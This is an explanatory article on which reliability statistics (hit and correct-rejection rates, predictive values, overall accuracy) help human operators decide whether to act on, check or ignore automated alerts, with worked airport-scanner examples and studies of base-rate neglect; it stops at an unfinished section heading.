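# Hit and correct-rejection rates, predictive values or overall success rate: which reliability statistic helps a human operator act on an AI alert

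## The statistics and how the base rate links them

An automated detector examines a stream of cases and raises an alert when it finds signs of some event, such as a weapon in a suitcase, a failing pump or a tumour on a scan. It may use a fixed limit on one sensor or a neural network, but the user often sees only a yes or no. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call these yes-or-no systems the most widely used decision aid and list flight decks, industrial control rooms, vehicles and medical equipment among the places where they are used. A human operator usually makes the final decision but also has other work to do, and so has to decide how far to rely on each message.

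Suppose an airport security officer uses a scanner that its supplier describes as "95% accurate", and the alarm sounds over a suitcase. The officer can treat the bag as dangerous at once, open it and look, or carry on with something else. The chance that the bag holds a threat could be 95%, but if threats are rare, it may be nearer 16%, even if the supplier's figure is correct.

A supplier who calls a baggage scanner "accurate" may be referring to the share of threats that set off the alarm, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, or the share of all bags that the scanner classifies correctly. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives a medical example. Physicians hear that an HIV test is 99% accurate, meaning that 99% of infected patients test positive and 99% of healthy patients test negative. A physician cannot work out from these figures alone how likely a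 patient who tests positive is to have HIV.

### Five figures from four counts

A yes-or-no detector either gives an alert, which signals an event, or stays silent, which signals no event. Since the event is either present or absent, each case has one of four outcomes. An alert is a hit if there is an event and a false alarm if there is not. Silence is a miss if there is an event and a correct rejection if there is not. The counts below describe 50 cases from a simulated threat detector that Du and colleagues built for an experiment.

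| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms | 24 |
| Silence | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections | 26 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which an event is present. Fifteen of the 50 cases contain a threat, so the base rate is 30%. In medicine, this is called prevalence. Five reliability statistics can be calculated from the four counts.

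| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | hits / (hits + misses) | 13/15 = 87% |
| Correct-rejection rate (specificity) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 24/35 = 69% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 13/24 = 54% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 24/26 = 92% |
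| Overall success rate (accuracy) | (hits + correct rejections) / all cases | 37/50 = 74% |

All five percentages describe one detector on one set of cases, and they run from 54% to 92%. A supplier could make the detector look good, or a rival could make it look bad, just by choosing which of these true figures to quote.

The statistics have different denominators. The hit rate is calculated over the 15 cases with a threat and the correct-rejection rate over the 35 without one, which are the columns of the table of counts. The PPV is calculated over the 24 alerts and the NPV over the 26 silences, which are the rows. An operator at work knows which row she is in, because she has either heard an alert or not, but she doesn't yet know whether there is a threat, which determines the column. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, explain to doctors that because the purpose of a diagnostic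 test is to make a diagnosis, its user needs the probability that the diagnosis is correct, which sensitivity and specificity do not give.

The overall success rate is the average of the two predictive values, weighted by the shares of alerts and silences. This detector gives an alert in 48% of cases and is right in 54% of those. It stays silent in the other 52% and is right in 92% of those. Its overall success rate is therefore (0.48 × 0.54) + (0.52 × 0.92), or 74%. An operator who applied that figure to every message would trust the detector's alerts too much and its silences too little.

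### From the hit rate to the predictive value

People can easily mistake the hit rate for the PPV, because both fractions have the same 13 hits as their numerator. The hit rate is P(alert | event), the probability of an alert given an event, and the PPV is P(event | alert), the probability of an event given an alert. Statisticians call such a pair inverse conditional probabilities. The two can differ greatly. For example, nearly every house fire produces smoke, but most smoke comes from something else. The correct-rejection rate, P(silence | no event), and the NPV, P(no event | silence), are the matching pair for silence.

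Bayes' rule turns one member of the pair into the other, and the derivation is short. Take the share of all cases that are hits. One can reach it from the side of the events, as the base rate times the hit rate, or from the side of the alerts, as the share of cases with an alert times the PPV. Both products describe the same cases, so they are equal:

share of alerts × PPV = base rate × hit rate

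Alerts have two origins. Some come from events that the detector catches, and they make up base rate × hit rate of all cases. The rest come from non-events that it wrongly flags, and they make up (1 − base rate) × (1 − correct-rejection rate). Adding the two gives the share of alerts, and dividing by that share gives the PPV:

PPV = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − correct-rejection rate)]

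For the detector in the table, 30% × 87% makes 26% of cases hits, and 70% × 31% makes 22% of cases false alarms. The PPV is 26 / (26 + 22), or 54%. With the counts to hand the whole calculation shrinks to 13 / (13 + 11). The same steps for silence give

NPV = [(1 − base rate) × correct-rejection rate] / [(1 − base rate) × correct-rejection rate + base rate × (1 − hit rate)]

The short equation above also shows that the hit rate and the PPV are equal only if the detector raises exactly as many alerts as there are events. Here it raises 24 alerts for 15 threats, so the PPV is 15/24 of the hit rate.

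Du and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the airport case. Their scanner has a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of 95% each, and 1% of bags contain a threat. Hits therefore make up 1% × 95% = 0.95% of all bags, and false alarms make up 99% × 5% = 4.95%. The PPV is 0.95 / (0.95 + 4.95), or about 16%.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 bags, 100 hold a threat. The scanner raises an alarm for 95 of these and misses 5. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. The officer therefore hears 590 alarms, of which 95, or about 16%, are real. Most alarms are false because harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, even though the scanner's error rate is the same for both. Psychologists call counts like these, all taken from one group of cases, natural frequencies.

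Du and colleagues conclude that, setting aside how serious it is to miss a threat, the officer need only check 16 of every 100 bags that trigger the alarm. This doesn't follow, because the officer can't know which 16 to check before looking. An alarm with a PPV of 16% is still informative, since it raises the chance of a threat in that bag from 1% to 16%.

The NPV also has to be read against the base rate. Of the 9,410 bags that pass without an alert, 5 hold a threat, so the NPV is 99.9%. That high figure mostly reflects how rare threats are, since a bag picked at random already has a 99% chance of being harmless. The absence of an alert lowers the chance of a threat from one in 100 to about one in 1,900.

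### The same scanner at other base rates

Now keep the scanner exactly as it is and change only how common threats are.

| Base rate | Real threats among alerts, per 10,000 bags | PPV | Threats among silences, per 10,000 bags | NPV | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 590 | 16% | 5 of 9,410 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 950 of 1,400 | 68% | 50 of 8,600 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 30% | 2,850 of 3,200 | 89% | 150 of 6,800 | 97.8% | 95% |

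As threats become more common, an alert is more likely to be right, and a bag that triggers no alert is less likely to be safe. The officer first took "95% accurate" to mean that 95 in 100 alerts are right, which would be true of this scanner only if half of all bags contained a threat.

Swings this large occur with real tests. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, about rapid antigen tests for the coronavirus. The test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. A positive result was right 2% of the time when 5 in every 10,000 people were infected, and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in every 10,000 were.

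Even very good detectors have a lower PPV when events are rare. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (2015), a paper on the scores that hospitals use to spot patients who are about to deteriorate, plots the PPV for a score with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% each. The curve falls steeply once fewer than 10% of patients have the condition. At a base rate of 2%, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 67% for that score. If its specificity were 96%, the PPV would be 34%. When events are rare, the PPV depends mostly on the correct-rejection rate, because nearly all cases are non-events. At the airport, a perfect hit rate would raise the PPV only from 16% to 17%, but raising the correct-rejection rate from 95% to 99% would bring it to 49%.

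The last column of the table is the odd one. While the PPV climbs from 16% to 89%, the overall success rate does not move. Eisenberg, writing in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, explains why. Overall accuracy lies between sensitivity and specificity, at a point that depends on the prevalence, and exactly midway when half the patients have the disease. As a formula:

overall success rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × correct-rejection rate

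The overall success rate is an average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, weighted by the base rate. It stays at 95% in the example only because both rates are 95%. The detector with 13 hits has two different rates, so its overall success rate is 74% at a base rate of 30% but would be 69% at a base rate of 1%.

When events are rare, a detector that never alerts can have a high overall success rate. Suppose the scanner's alarm has come unplugged. At a base rate of 1%, the scanner is still right about all 9,900 harmless bags in 10,000, so its overall success rate is 99%, four points higher than that of the working scanner, which found 95 of the 100 threats. The unplugged scanner's NPV is also 99%. The fault shows in its hit rate, which is zero, and its PPV is undefined because there are no alerts to divide by. Events are more common in the 50 cases of the first table, but a detector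 that never alerted would still be right 70% of the time, compared with 74% for the detector that had 13 hits. An overall success rate therefore needs to be compared with the share of cases that contain no event, since a detector that never alerts achieves that rate.

### Which figures carry over to a new site

Even if operators need the predictive values, suppliers would have difficulty printing them. These values depend on how common threats are, and a supplier who has tested a scanner at one airport does not know how common threats are at the next.

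In principle, the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate do not depend on the base rate. The hit rate concerns only cases with an event, and the correct-rejection rate only cases without one, so adding more harmless bags to the stream leaves both unchanged. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how operators use unreliable detectors, calls the two rates intrinsic characteristics of the detector. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while both predictive values change with the prevalence. If the detector with 13 hits moves from a site with a base rate of 30% to one with a base rate of 1%, its hit rate stays at 87% and its correct-rejection rate at 69%, but its PPV drops from 54% to about 3% and its NPV rises from 92% to 99.8%.

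The argument is strong for a buyer choosing between two products. Schuler's worked example is a detector with 32 hits, 8 misses, 24 false alarms and 36 correct rejections. It catches fewer events than the detector of Du and colleagues (80% against 87%) and stays silent on fewer non-events (60% against 69%), so it is worse on both counts. Yet its PPV is higher, 57% against 54%, because events make up 40% of Schuler's cases and only 30% of Du and colleagues'. Someone who compared the two by PPV alone would buy the worse detector. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* (2020), a guide for developers of medical tests, makes the same distinction, with sensitivity and specificity for comparing devices across different populations and predictive values for the patients and clinicians who have to act on a result. In the guide's example, a test with a sensitivity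 of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a PPV of 82% where half the people have the condition and 19% where 5% have it.

Anyone who has the hit rate, the correct-rejection rate and the local base rate can calculate the local predictive values with the formulas above, but a PPV measured elsewhere is not enough on its own to calculate them.

All of this assumes that events and non-events at the new site resemble those at the old one, which is often untrue. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that most conditions come in degrees and that a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the dividing line. Sensitivity or specificity will therefore be lower in a place with many borderline cases than in one where nearly everyone is clearly ill or clearly well. Their example is a hypothetical pregnancy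 test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either well into a pregnancy or, as friends and relatives of the patients, very probably not pregnant. The test looks better there than it would in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. A baggage scanner tested on whole pistols could likewise have a lower hit rate in use if smugglers took theirs apart.

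In one simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues moved a whole population towards or away from the dividing line, and sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% as the prevalence changed. A test from a high-prevalence setting, such as a hospital, will usually have a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity in a low-prevalence one, such as general practice. They then imagine a family doctor who finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and it gives 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. The other tested the general population and gives 72% and 92%. In the doctor's own practice, 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection. Even with this base rate and the right formula, the doctor could be far out, because a positive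 result means a 78% chance of infection on the hospital figures and a 50% chance on the population figures.

That is a serious qualification, but it applies to the PPV too. The hit rate, the correct-rejection rate and the PPV all depend on the mix of easy and hard cases, and the PPV also depends on the base rate. The safest course is to measure the detector on the kinds of cases it will be used on, as Usher-Smith and colleagues also recommend.

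In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling events from background noise, the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate depend on the detector's discriminability and its alert threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the detector's average reading for events and its average reading for non-events, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of zero does no better than chance. The alert threshold, written c, sets how strong a reading must be to trigger an alert. It is negative for a detector that alerts readily and positive for one that alerts sparingly.

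Du and colleagues obtained their 13 hits and 24 correct rejections from a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.25, after rounding to whole cases. If c were +0.25, with d′ and the 30% base rate unchanged, the theory would give a hit rate of 69% and a correct-rejection rate of 84%. The PPV would rise to 65% and the overall success rate would rise from 74% to about 80%, but the NPV would fall to 86% and the detector would miss about twice as many threats. A site that raises its alarm threshold to reduce false alarms therefore needs new figures, and the overall success rate may give it a false impression of improvement.

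### Acting on an alert and trusting a silence

An operator has two separate habits to form: compliance, which is the response to an alert, and reliance, which is the response to silence. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist at Tel Aviv University, drew this distinction in 2001, and most research on alerts has used it since. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as one who quickly turns from the current task to the alarm and starts to respond. A reliant operator gets on with other work and counts on the system to raise an alarm if something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer call the two habits "somewhat independent" because different factors affect them. For example, an operator who is tired of false alarms may ignore alerts but still feel safe when the system is silent.

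Both words refer to behaviour. The 2016 review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that they don't imply anything about what the operator feels, and that trust is only one possible cause of that behaviour.

Many operators can also check for themselves whether the system is right. Schuler calls whatever they can consult "alarm validity information", such as a photograph, a video feed or the inside of the suitcase. Looking at this evidence before accepting or rejecting the system's message is called cross-checking. It removes some of the uncertainty but takes time from other work.

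Whether an operator who cross-checks an alarm has complied with it depends on the definition of compliance. An officer who hears the alarm, opens the bag, finds a knife and reports it has complied in Meyer's sense, by turning to the alarm and acting. Du and colleagues would not count this as compliance, because they measure the probability that a person reports a threat after an alert without looking at the images first. They likewise measure reliance as the probability that a person neither reports nor looks when the detector is silent. "Blind compliance" and "blind reliance" are clearer names for these narrower measures. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) instead derives compliance and reliance from how far participants shifted from their unaided threshold for calling something an event when the system showed a red or a green cue.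 A high compliance score can therefore reflect different conduct in different experiments.

The PPV is the chance that an operator who complies blindly is right, and the NPV is the chance that an operator who relies blindly is right. How high either must be to justify skipping the check depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake does. The two habits also apply at very different rates. At the airport with its 1% base rate, the scanner raises no alarm for 94% of bags, so most of the time an officer can save by skipping checks comes from those bags.

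## What an operator must know to follow, check or ignore an alert

At a base rate of 1%, the airport scanner's alerts have a PPV of 16%. Whether the officer should open every bag that triggers one depends on how bad it is to miss a threat, how bad it is to respond when there is no threat, and how burdensome it is to look inside. Jessie Yang, who also worked on Du and colleagues' experiment, weighed these factors against the PPV in a 2024 working paper. Schuler, her doctoral student, sets out the resulting rule in his dissertation.

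### Three responses to an alert

An operator who hears an alert can act on it at once, ignore it, or pay to check. Acting gives a hit if there is an event and a false alarm if there is not. Ignoring gives a miss or a correct rejection. These outcomes belong to the operator's final decision, so if the officer ignores one of the scanner's false alarms, she ends up with a correct rejection. Yang assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which means that an operator who checks never ends up with a miss or a false alarm but always pays for the check. The expected values are:

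acting = PPV × value of a hit − (1 − PPV) × cost of a false alarm

ignoring = (1 − PPV) × value of a correct rejection − PPV × cost of a miss

checking = PPV × value of a hit + (1 − PPV) × value of a correct rejection − cost of checking

Take checking against acting. Both catch a real event, so the value of a hit cancels out. Checking is better only when the alert is false, because the operator then gains the value of a correct rejection and avoids the cost of a false alarm. Call the sum of the two the false-alarm penalty. A share of 1 − PPV of the alerts are false, so checking beats acting when (1 − PPV) × false-alarm penalty is larger than the cost of checking. Rearranged, this gives the upper bound:

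PPV < 1 − cost of checking / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

Against ignoring, checking is better only when the alert is real. The operator then gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss, and the sum of these is the miss penalty. Checking beats ignoring when PPV × miss penalty is larger than the cost of checking, which gives the lower bound:

PPV > cost of checking / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

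The operator should ignore every alert if the PPV is below the lower bound, check every alert if it is between the two bounds, and act on every alert if it is above the upper bound. In Schuler's illustration, the four values and costs are equal and the cost of a check is half the value of a hit, so the bounds are 25% and 75%.

Some operators have no way to check, and for others it costs too much. If the cost is high enough, the lower bound rises above the upper one and no PPV justifies a check. Only acting and ignoring remain, and setting their values equal gives a single threshold. The operator should act when

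PPV > false-alarm penalty / (miss penalty + false-alarm penalty)

With equal penalties, the threshold is 50%.

Checking was not worthwhile in Schuler's own experiment. He had 125 students play drone operators, who kept a drifting circle on target while a detector warned them of threats in photographs. A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing, so both penalties were 5. On trials where participants looked at the photographs, they scored an average of 3.97 fewer points for tracking than on the other trials. The lower bound is therefore 79.4% and the upper bound 20.6%, so by this rule nobody should have checked. Participants should have acted on every alert in the two groups with a PPV of 57% or 67%, and ignored every alert in the three groups with a PPV of 18%, 33% or 46%. The figure of 3.97 may be too high, since participants chose when to check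 and the poorer trackers may have checked more often. But with both penalties at 5, a check can gain at most 2.5 points, so the true tracking loss would have to be below 2.5 points for checking to be worthwhile.

Medicine has had a closely related rule for decades, although Schuler presents this one as filling a gap in automation research. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between. These thresholds also account for the test's reliability and risks, which Yang's rule leaves out.

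### Alerts and silences at the airport

Suppose that at the airport the penalty is 100 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for opening a bag. The lower bound is then 1/100, or 1%, and the upper bound is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. A PPV of 16% lies between them, so the officer should open every bag that triggers an alert. Compared with a perfect decision, opening the bag loses her 1 per alert. Treating it as dangerous without looking would lose her 2 in the 84% of cases where it is harmless, or 1.68 on average. Ignoring the alert would lose her 100 in the other 16%, or 16 on average.

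The same reasoning covers silence, with the chance of an event after silence, 1 − NPV, in place of the PPV. The operator should rely on the silence without checking when

NPV > 1 − cost of checking / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

and, if she cannot check, when

NPV > miss penalty / (miss penalty + false-alarm penalty)

At the airport, the officer should leave bags unopened if they don't trigger an alert, because the scanner's negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.9%, above the 99% threshold for doing so. Opening one of these bags would add a loss of 1 and prevent an average loss of about 0.05.

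Over 10,000 bags, the officer loses 590 on checks under this policy and 500 on the five threats that pass without an alert, a total of 1,090. Without a scanner, she would lose 10,000 whether she opened every bag or none. So the scanner is very useful to her, even though most of its alerts are false.

The advice to check may change if a check doesn't always reveal the truth. If a search finds only nine threats in ten, 1.6% of alerts end in a missed threat, and the average loss from checking rises from 1 to 2.6. Treating every flagged bag as dangerous is then the better choice, with an average loss of 1.68. This holds whenever a search misses more than about 4% of threats. An operator therefore needs to know how often her check misses a threat, as well as the loss from checking itself.

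### One scanner, several best responses

The next table keeps the scanner and the penalties fixed, assumes a perfect check again, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Chance of a threat after an alert | Best response to an alert | Chance of a threat after silence | Best response to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | Check | 0.05% | Leave alone |
| 10% | 68% | Act without checking | 0.6% | Leave alone |
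| 30% | 89% | Act without checking | 2.2% | Check |

The hit rate, the correct-rejection rate and the overall success rate are 95% in every row, so an officer who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which row applies to her. At a base rate of 30%, she should open the bags that raise no alert and act on alerts without checking them, which is close to the opposite of what she should do at 1%. The NPV at 30% is 97.8%, which is high but still below the 99% that these penalties require for leaving a bag unopened.

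The overall success rate can do more harm. Suppose the officer at the 1% airport takes the 95% success rate as the chance that any given message is correct. She then puts the chance of a threat at 95% after an alert and 5% after silence. Under the rule, she would act on every alert without looking and open every silent bag. She would lose 990 on harmless bags that triggered an alert and 9,410 on checks of silent ones, a total of 10,400, which is more than she would lose with no scanner at all. Most of the loss comes from her mistake about silence, because silent bags are so common.

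The two predictive values identify the row but not the penalties, so the best response to an alert with a PPV of 16% could be to follow, check or ignore it. With the penalties above, the officer should check. If a long queue doubles the penalty for checking to 2, checking is no longer worthwhile and she should act at once, since 16% is well above the single threshold of 2%. If the detector looks for something minor, with a miss penalty of 5, the lower bound for checking is 20% and she should ignore the alert. A supplier therefore can't state the right response alongside the PPV without knowing the customer's penalties.

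### Why the best response rate is not the predictive value

Du and colleagues instead call the predictive values the "gold standard" of behaviour and judge participants by how close their rates of blind compliance and blind reliance come to these values. For a detector with a PPV of 78% and an NPV of 97%, they take the best rates to be 78% for blind compliance and 97% for blind reliance.

In psychology, probability matching means giving a response about as often as it is likely to be right. It generally produces worse results than choosing the best response every time. Suppose an operator cannot check alerts from the detector with a PPV of 78%, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If she acts on every alert, she is right 78% of the time. If she acts on a random 78% of alerts and ignores the rest, she is right in 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22 of cases, or 66%. Mixing two responses gives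 an average result between their separate results, so it can equal the better one only when the two are tied.

At the airport, an officer who followed this standard would open 16% of the 590 bags that trigger an alert, or about 95. Since she has to pick them blindly, she would find about 15 threats and miss about 80. The standard is no better for checking silences. An NPV of 92% means that a threat is present in 8 of every 100 silences, but an operator who checks 8 of those 100 at random will find fewer than one threat on average.

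In the experiment, a correct decision about a threat was worth up to 5 points, as it later was in Schuler's. The weaker of the two detectors had a PPV of 54%, so checking one of its alerts could gain a participant at most 46% of 5 points, or 2.3 points. If a check lost the participant fewer points than it gained, the best rate of blind compliance was zero. If it lost more, the best rate was 100%, and Schuler's estimate of 3.97 points lost per check suggests that it did. Either way, 54% was not the best rate. For silence, the standard happens to be nearly right. With an NPV of 92%, a check could gain only about 0.4 points, so the best rate of blind reliance was probably 100%, which is close to 92%. The standard is therefore more trustworthy for judging what participants did when the detector was silent than how they responded to alerts.

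An operator's rate of agreement with alerts can equal the PPV, but this is different from her rate of blind compliance. Schuler points out that people who can always see the truth will agree with a detector exactly as often as it is right. An officer who opens all 590 bags and reports the threats she finds agrees with 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, without complying blindly with any of them. Schuler conflates the two rates when he writes that an operator between the two bounds should comply at a rate equal to the PPV and otherwise check. By the expected values he gives, she should check every time, and her agreement with the alerts will then equal the PPV.

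An operator may still have good reasons to treat some alerts differently. Checking an alert may disrupt her other work more in a busy hour than in a quiet one, or she may have noticed something about a particular case.

### The operator's own evidence

Most operators can see some evidence before they do a full check. The officer may have an X-ray image in front of her, which takes a second to look at but is seldom conclusive. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such jobs with signal detection theory. They call the operator an "alerted monitor", who watches a process with the support of an automatic alerting system. Later researchers treat the operator and the system as two detectors, each with its own information, and study how the operator should combine the two sources.

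The simplest way to combine them is with odds. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is when there is an event as when there is none:

odds of an event = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of the message × likelihood ratio of the operator's own evidence

The hit and correct-rejection rates are used to calculate the likelihood ratios of an alert and of silence. The likelihood ratio of an alert is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 1 − correct-rejection rate. For the scanner, that is 95/5, or 19. The likelihood ratio of silence is (1 − hit rate) divided by the correct-rejection rate, or 1/19. An alert therefore changes odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

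The officer can now add what she sees in the image. After an alert, she should let the bag pass unopened only if its image is more than 19 times as common among harmless bags as among dangerous ones, which brings the chance of a threat below 1%. She should treat the bag as dangerous without opening it if the image is more than about five times as common among dangerous bags as among harmless ones, which brings the chance above 50%. If there is no alert, she should open the bag if the image is more than 19 times as common among dangerous bags as among harmless ones.

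The likelihood ratio also lets her use knowledge that a printed PPV leaves out. Suppose a tip-off has convinced her that this passenger's bag has a 10% chance of containing a threat. Her odds are 1 to 9 before the scan and 19 to 9 after an alert, which is a 68% chance. The PPV of 16% would mislead her here because it describes the average bag that triggers an alert. To use the likelihood ratio, she needs both the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, because a detector that always sounds the alarm has a hit rate of 100% but a likelihood ratio of 1.

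Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the scanner's mistakes are independent of the officer's, both among bags that hold a threat and among bags that don't. If the scanner's software analyzes the same X-ray image the officer sees, both may mistake an odd but harmless shape for a threat. Multiplying the ratios would then count much of the same evidence twice.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express the same idea as a choice of cutoffs. The operator turns what she sees into a reading and acts if it exceeds a cutoff, which should be lower after an alert and higher after silence. In their example, the operator and the aid each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Readings average +0.5 when there is an event and −0.5 when there is none. The best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after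 an alert and 0.31 after silence. These figures imply a base rate of 50% and a PPV of 65%, but an operator who uses the best cutoff will act on about 91% of alerts. So the proportion of alerts an operator should follow need not equal the PPV, even when she should reject some of them.

Measured as a likelihood ratio, the evidence this operator needs before she acts is about five times as strong after silence as after an alert. That factor depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the operator's skill or the penalties. But skill does affect how often the operator's own evidence is strong enough to change the decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) includes an example in which that evidence is never strong enough. A control-room operator receives an alert that a milk container is empty and must either start cleaning it or go and look. A needless inspection costs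 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The operator should start cleaning after every alert, even when she suspects that it is false.

Skill also limits how much an operator and an aid can achieve together. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if each has a d′ of 1, their combined d′ can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2, adding an operator with a d′ of 1 raises the combined d′ only to 2.06. These gains are probably overestimates, because the calculations assume that the operator and the aid make mistakes independently. An operator who gives the weaker source too much weight can easily do worse than the better source alone.

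Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to sort long rectangles from short ones, as a stand-in for factory inspection, with the help of a red or green signal. In one condition, students whose own d′ was 1 worked with an aid whose d′ was 2.3. They reached a combined d′ of 2.0, so they would have done better to copy the aid every time. Douer and Meyer attribute the shortfall mainly to students who overestimated their own ability. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants also gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI.

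Even so, the better detector should not necessarily decide alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out that full automation may not be best if people have information that the AI lacks. The officer's tip-off would be such information. An operator who knows the PPV still has to judge how far to trust her own evidence. To find out, her employer would have to test her on cases with known answers, as the supplier tested the detector.

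## Written problems: can people turn hit rates into predictive values?

If a supplier states only a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate, the operator has to work out how likely an alert is to be right. To test whether people can do this, psychologists since the 1970s have given them short written problems with a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In the best-known problem, 1% of women who attend breast screening at age forty have breast cancer. A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. What is the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer?

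Bayes' rule gives 7.8%. The problem goes back to Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), which concluded that many physicians make major errors with such figures. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recounts that 95 of 100 physicians put the probability between 70% and 80%. Gerd Gigerenzer writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that he got the same result from 160 gynaecologists in 2007.

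### Two errors that can look the same

A physician who answers "80%" may have ignored the base rate (base-rate neglect) or mistaken the hit rate for the PPV (inverse confusion). Someone who neglects the base rate treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test. If she still allows for false alarms, she would answer 80 / (80 + 9.6), or 89%. Inverse confusion would lead her to answer 80%, which is closer to what Eddy's physicians said.

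Both errors lead to the same answer in the cab problem, another classic. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave such problems mainly to university applicants sitting their entrance exams. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. A court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was Green is 41%, but 36% of respondents answered 80%, which was also the median answer. Only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%.

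The witness's hit rate, correct-rejection rate and overall success rate are all 80%, so he resembles a detector that its supplier describes as "80% accurate". Bar-Hillel describes the tempting but mistaken argument that because he is right 80% of the time, there is an 80% chance that he is right this time. In some versions, the witness named the more common colour instead, which raised the chance that he was right to 96%, but the typical answer still matched his accuracy. So people trusted a report of the rare colour too much and a report of the common colour too little. An operator who applies the overall success rate to every message makes the same mistake when events are rare.

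People also neglect base rates when there is no hit rate to confuse with the PPV. Bar-Hillel told 37 people that suicide was three times as common among single young adults as among married ones, and that 80% of young adults were married. She asked how many of 100 suicides among young adults were by single people. The right answer is about 43. The median answer was 75, which would be right only if half of young adults were single.

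Bar-Hillel argues that people leave base rates out because they consider them irrelevant. In one experiment she cites, Lyon and Slovic offered people a choice of arguments about the cab. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though the correct argument was on the list. In another, Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and his respondents gave no sign of noticing. An operator who has only a scanner's hit rate and correct-rejection rate may likewise not realise that she also needs the base rate to work out how likely an alert is to be right.

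People sometimes use base rates. *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), the journal version of Bar-Hillel's report, describes experiments in which people used base rates that seemed as relevant as the other evidence. Shultz, a psychologist at McGill University, varied both the base rates and the figures for the evidence. He found that base rates moved people's answers in the right direction, but by less than the figures for the evidence did.

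Bar-Hillel (1983) discusses inverse confusion as one of several explanations for base-rate neglect in *The Base Rate Fallacy Controversy*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked students to write down their working, because finding out how often this confusion occurs requires seeing how people reach their answers. The table below classifies 433 answers to 15 problems that gave a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate as percentages. The middle column shows each method's answer to the breast-screening problem.

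| Method | Result for breast screening | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 7.8% | 69 |
| Hit rate, or a figure within 5 points of it | about 80% | 99 |
| Base rate × hit rate | 0.8% | 39 |
| Hit rate − false-alarm rate | 70% | 30 |
| Base rate alone | 1% | 6 |
| Rarer or unidentified methods | | 190 |

Students gave the hit rate, or something close to it, more often than they calculated correctly. Another 39 answers took account of the base rate but left out the false alarms, which makes the result far too low. These two errors could lead an operator to opposite mistakes. At the airport with a 1% base rate, the officer should check every flagged bag. If she mistook the hit rate for the PPV, she would act on the alert without checking the bag. If she only multiplied the base rate by the hit rate, she would get 0.95%, just below the 1% at which a check becomes worthwhile,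 and would ignore the alert.

### Why counts are easier

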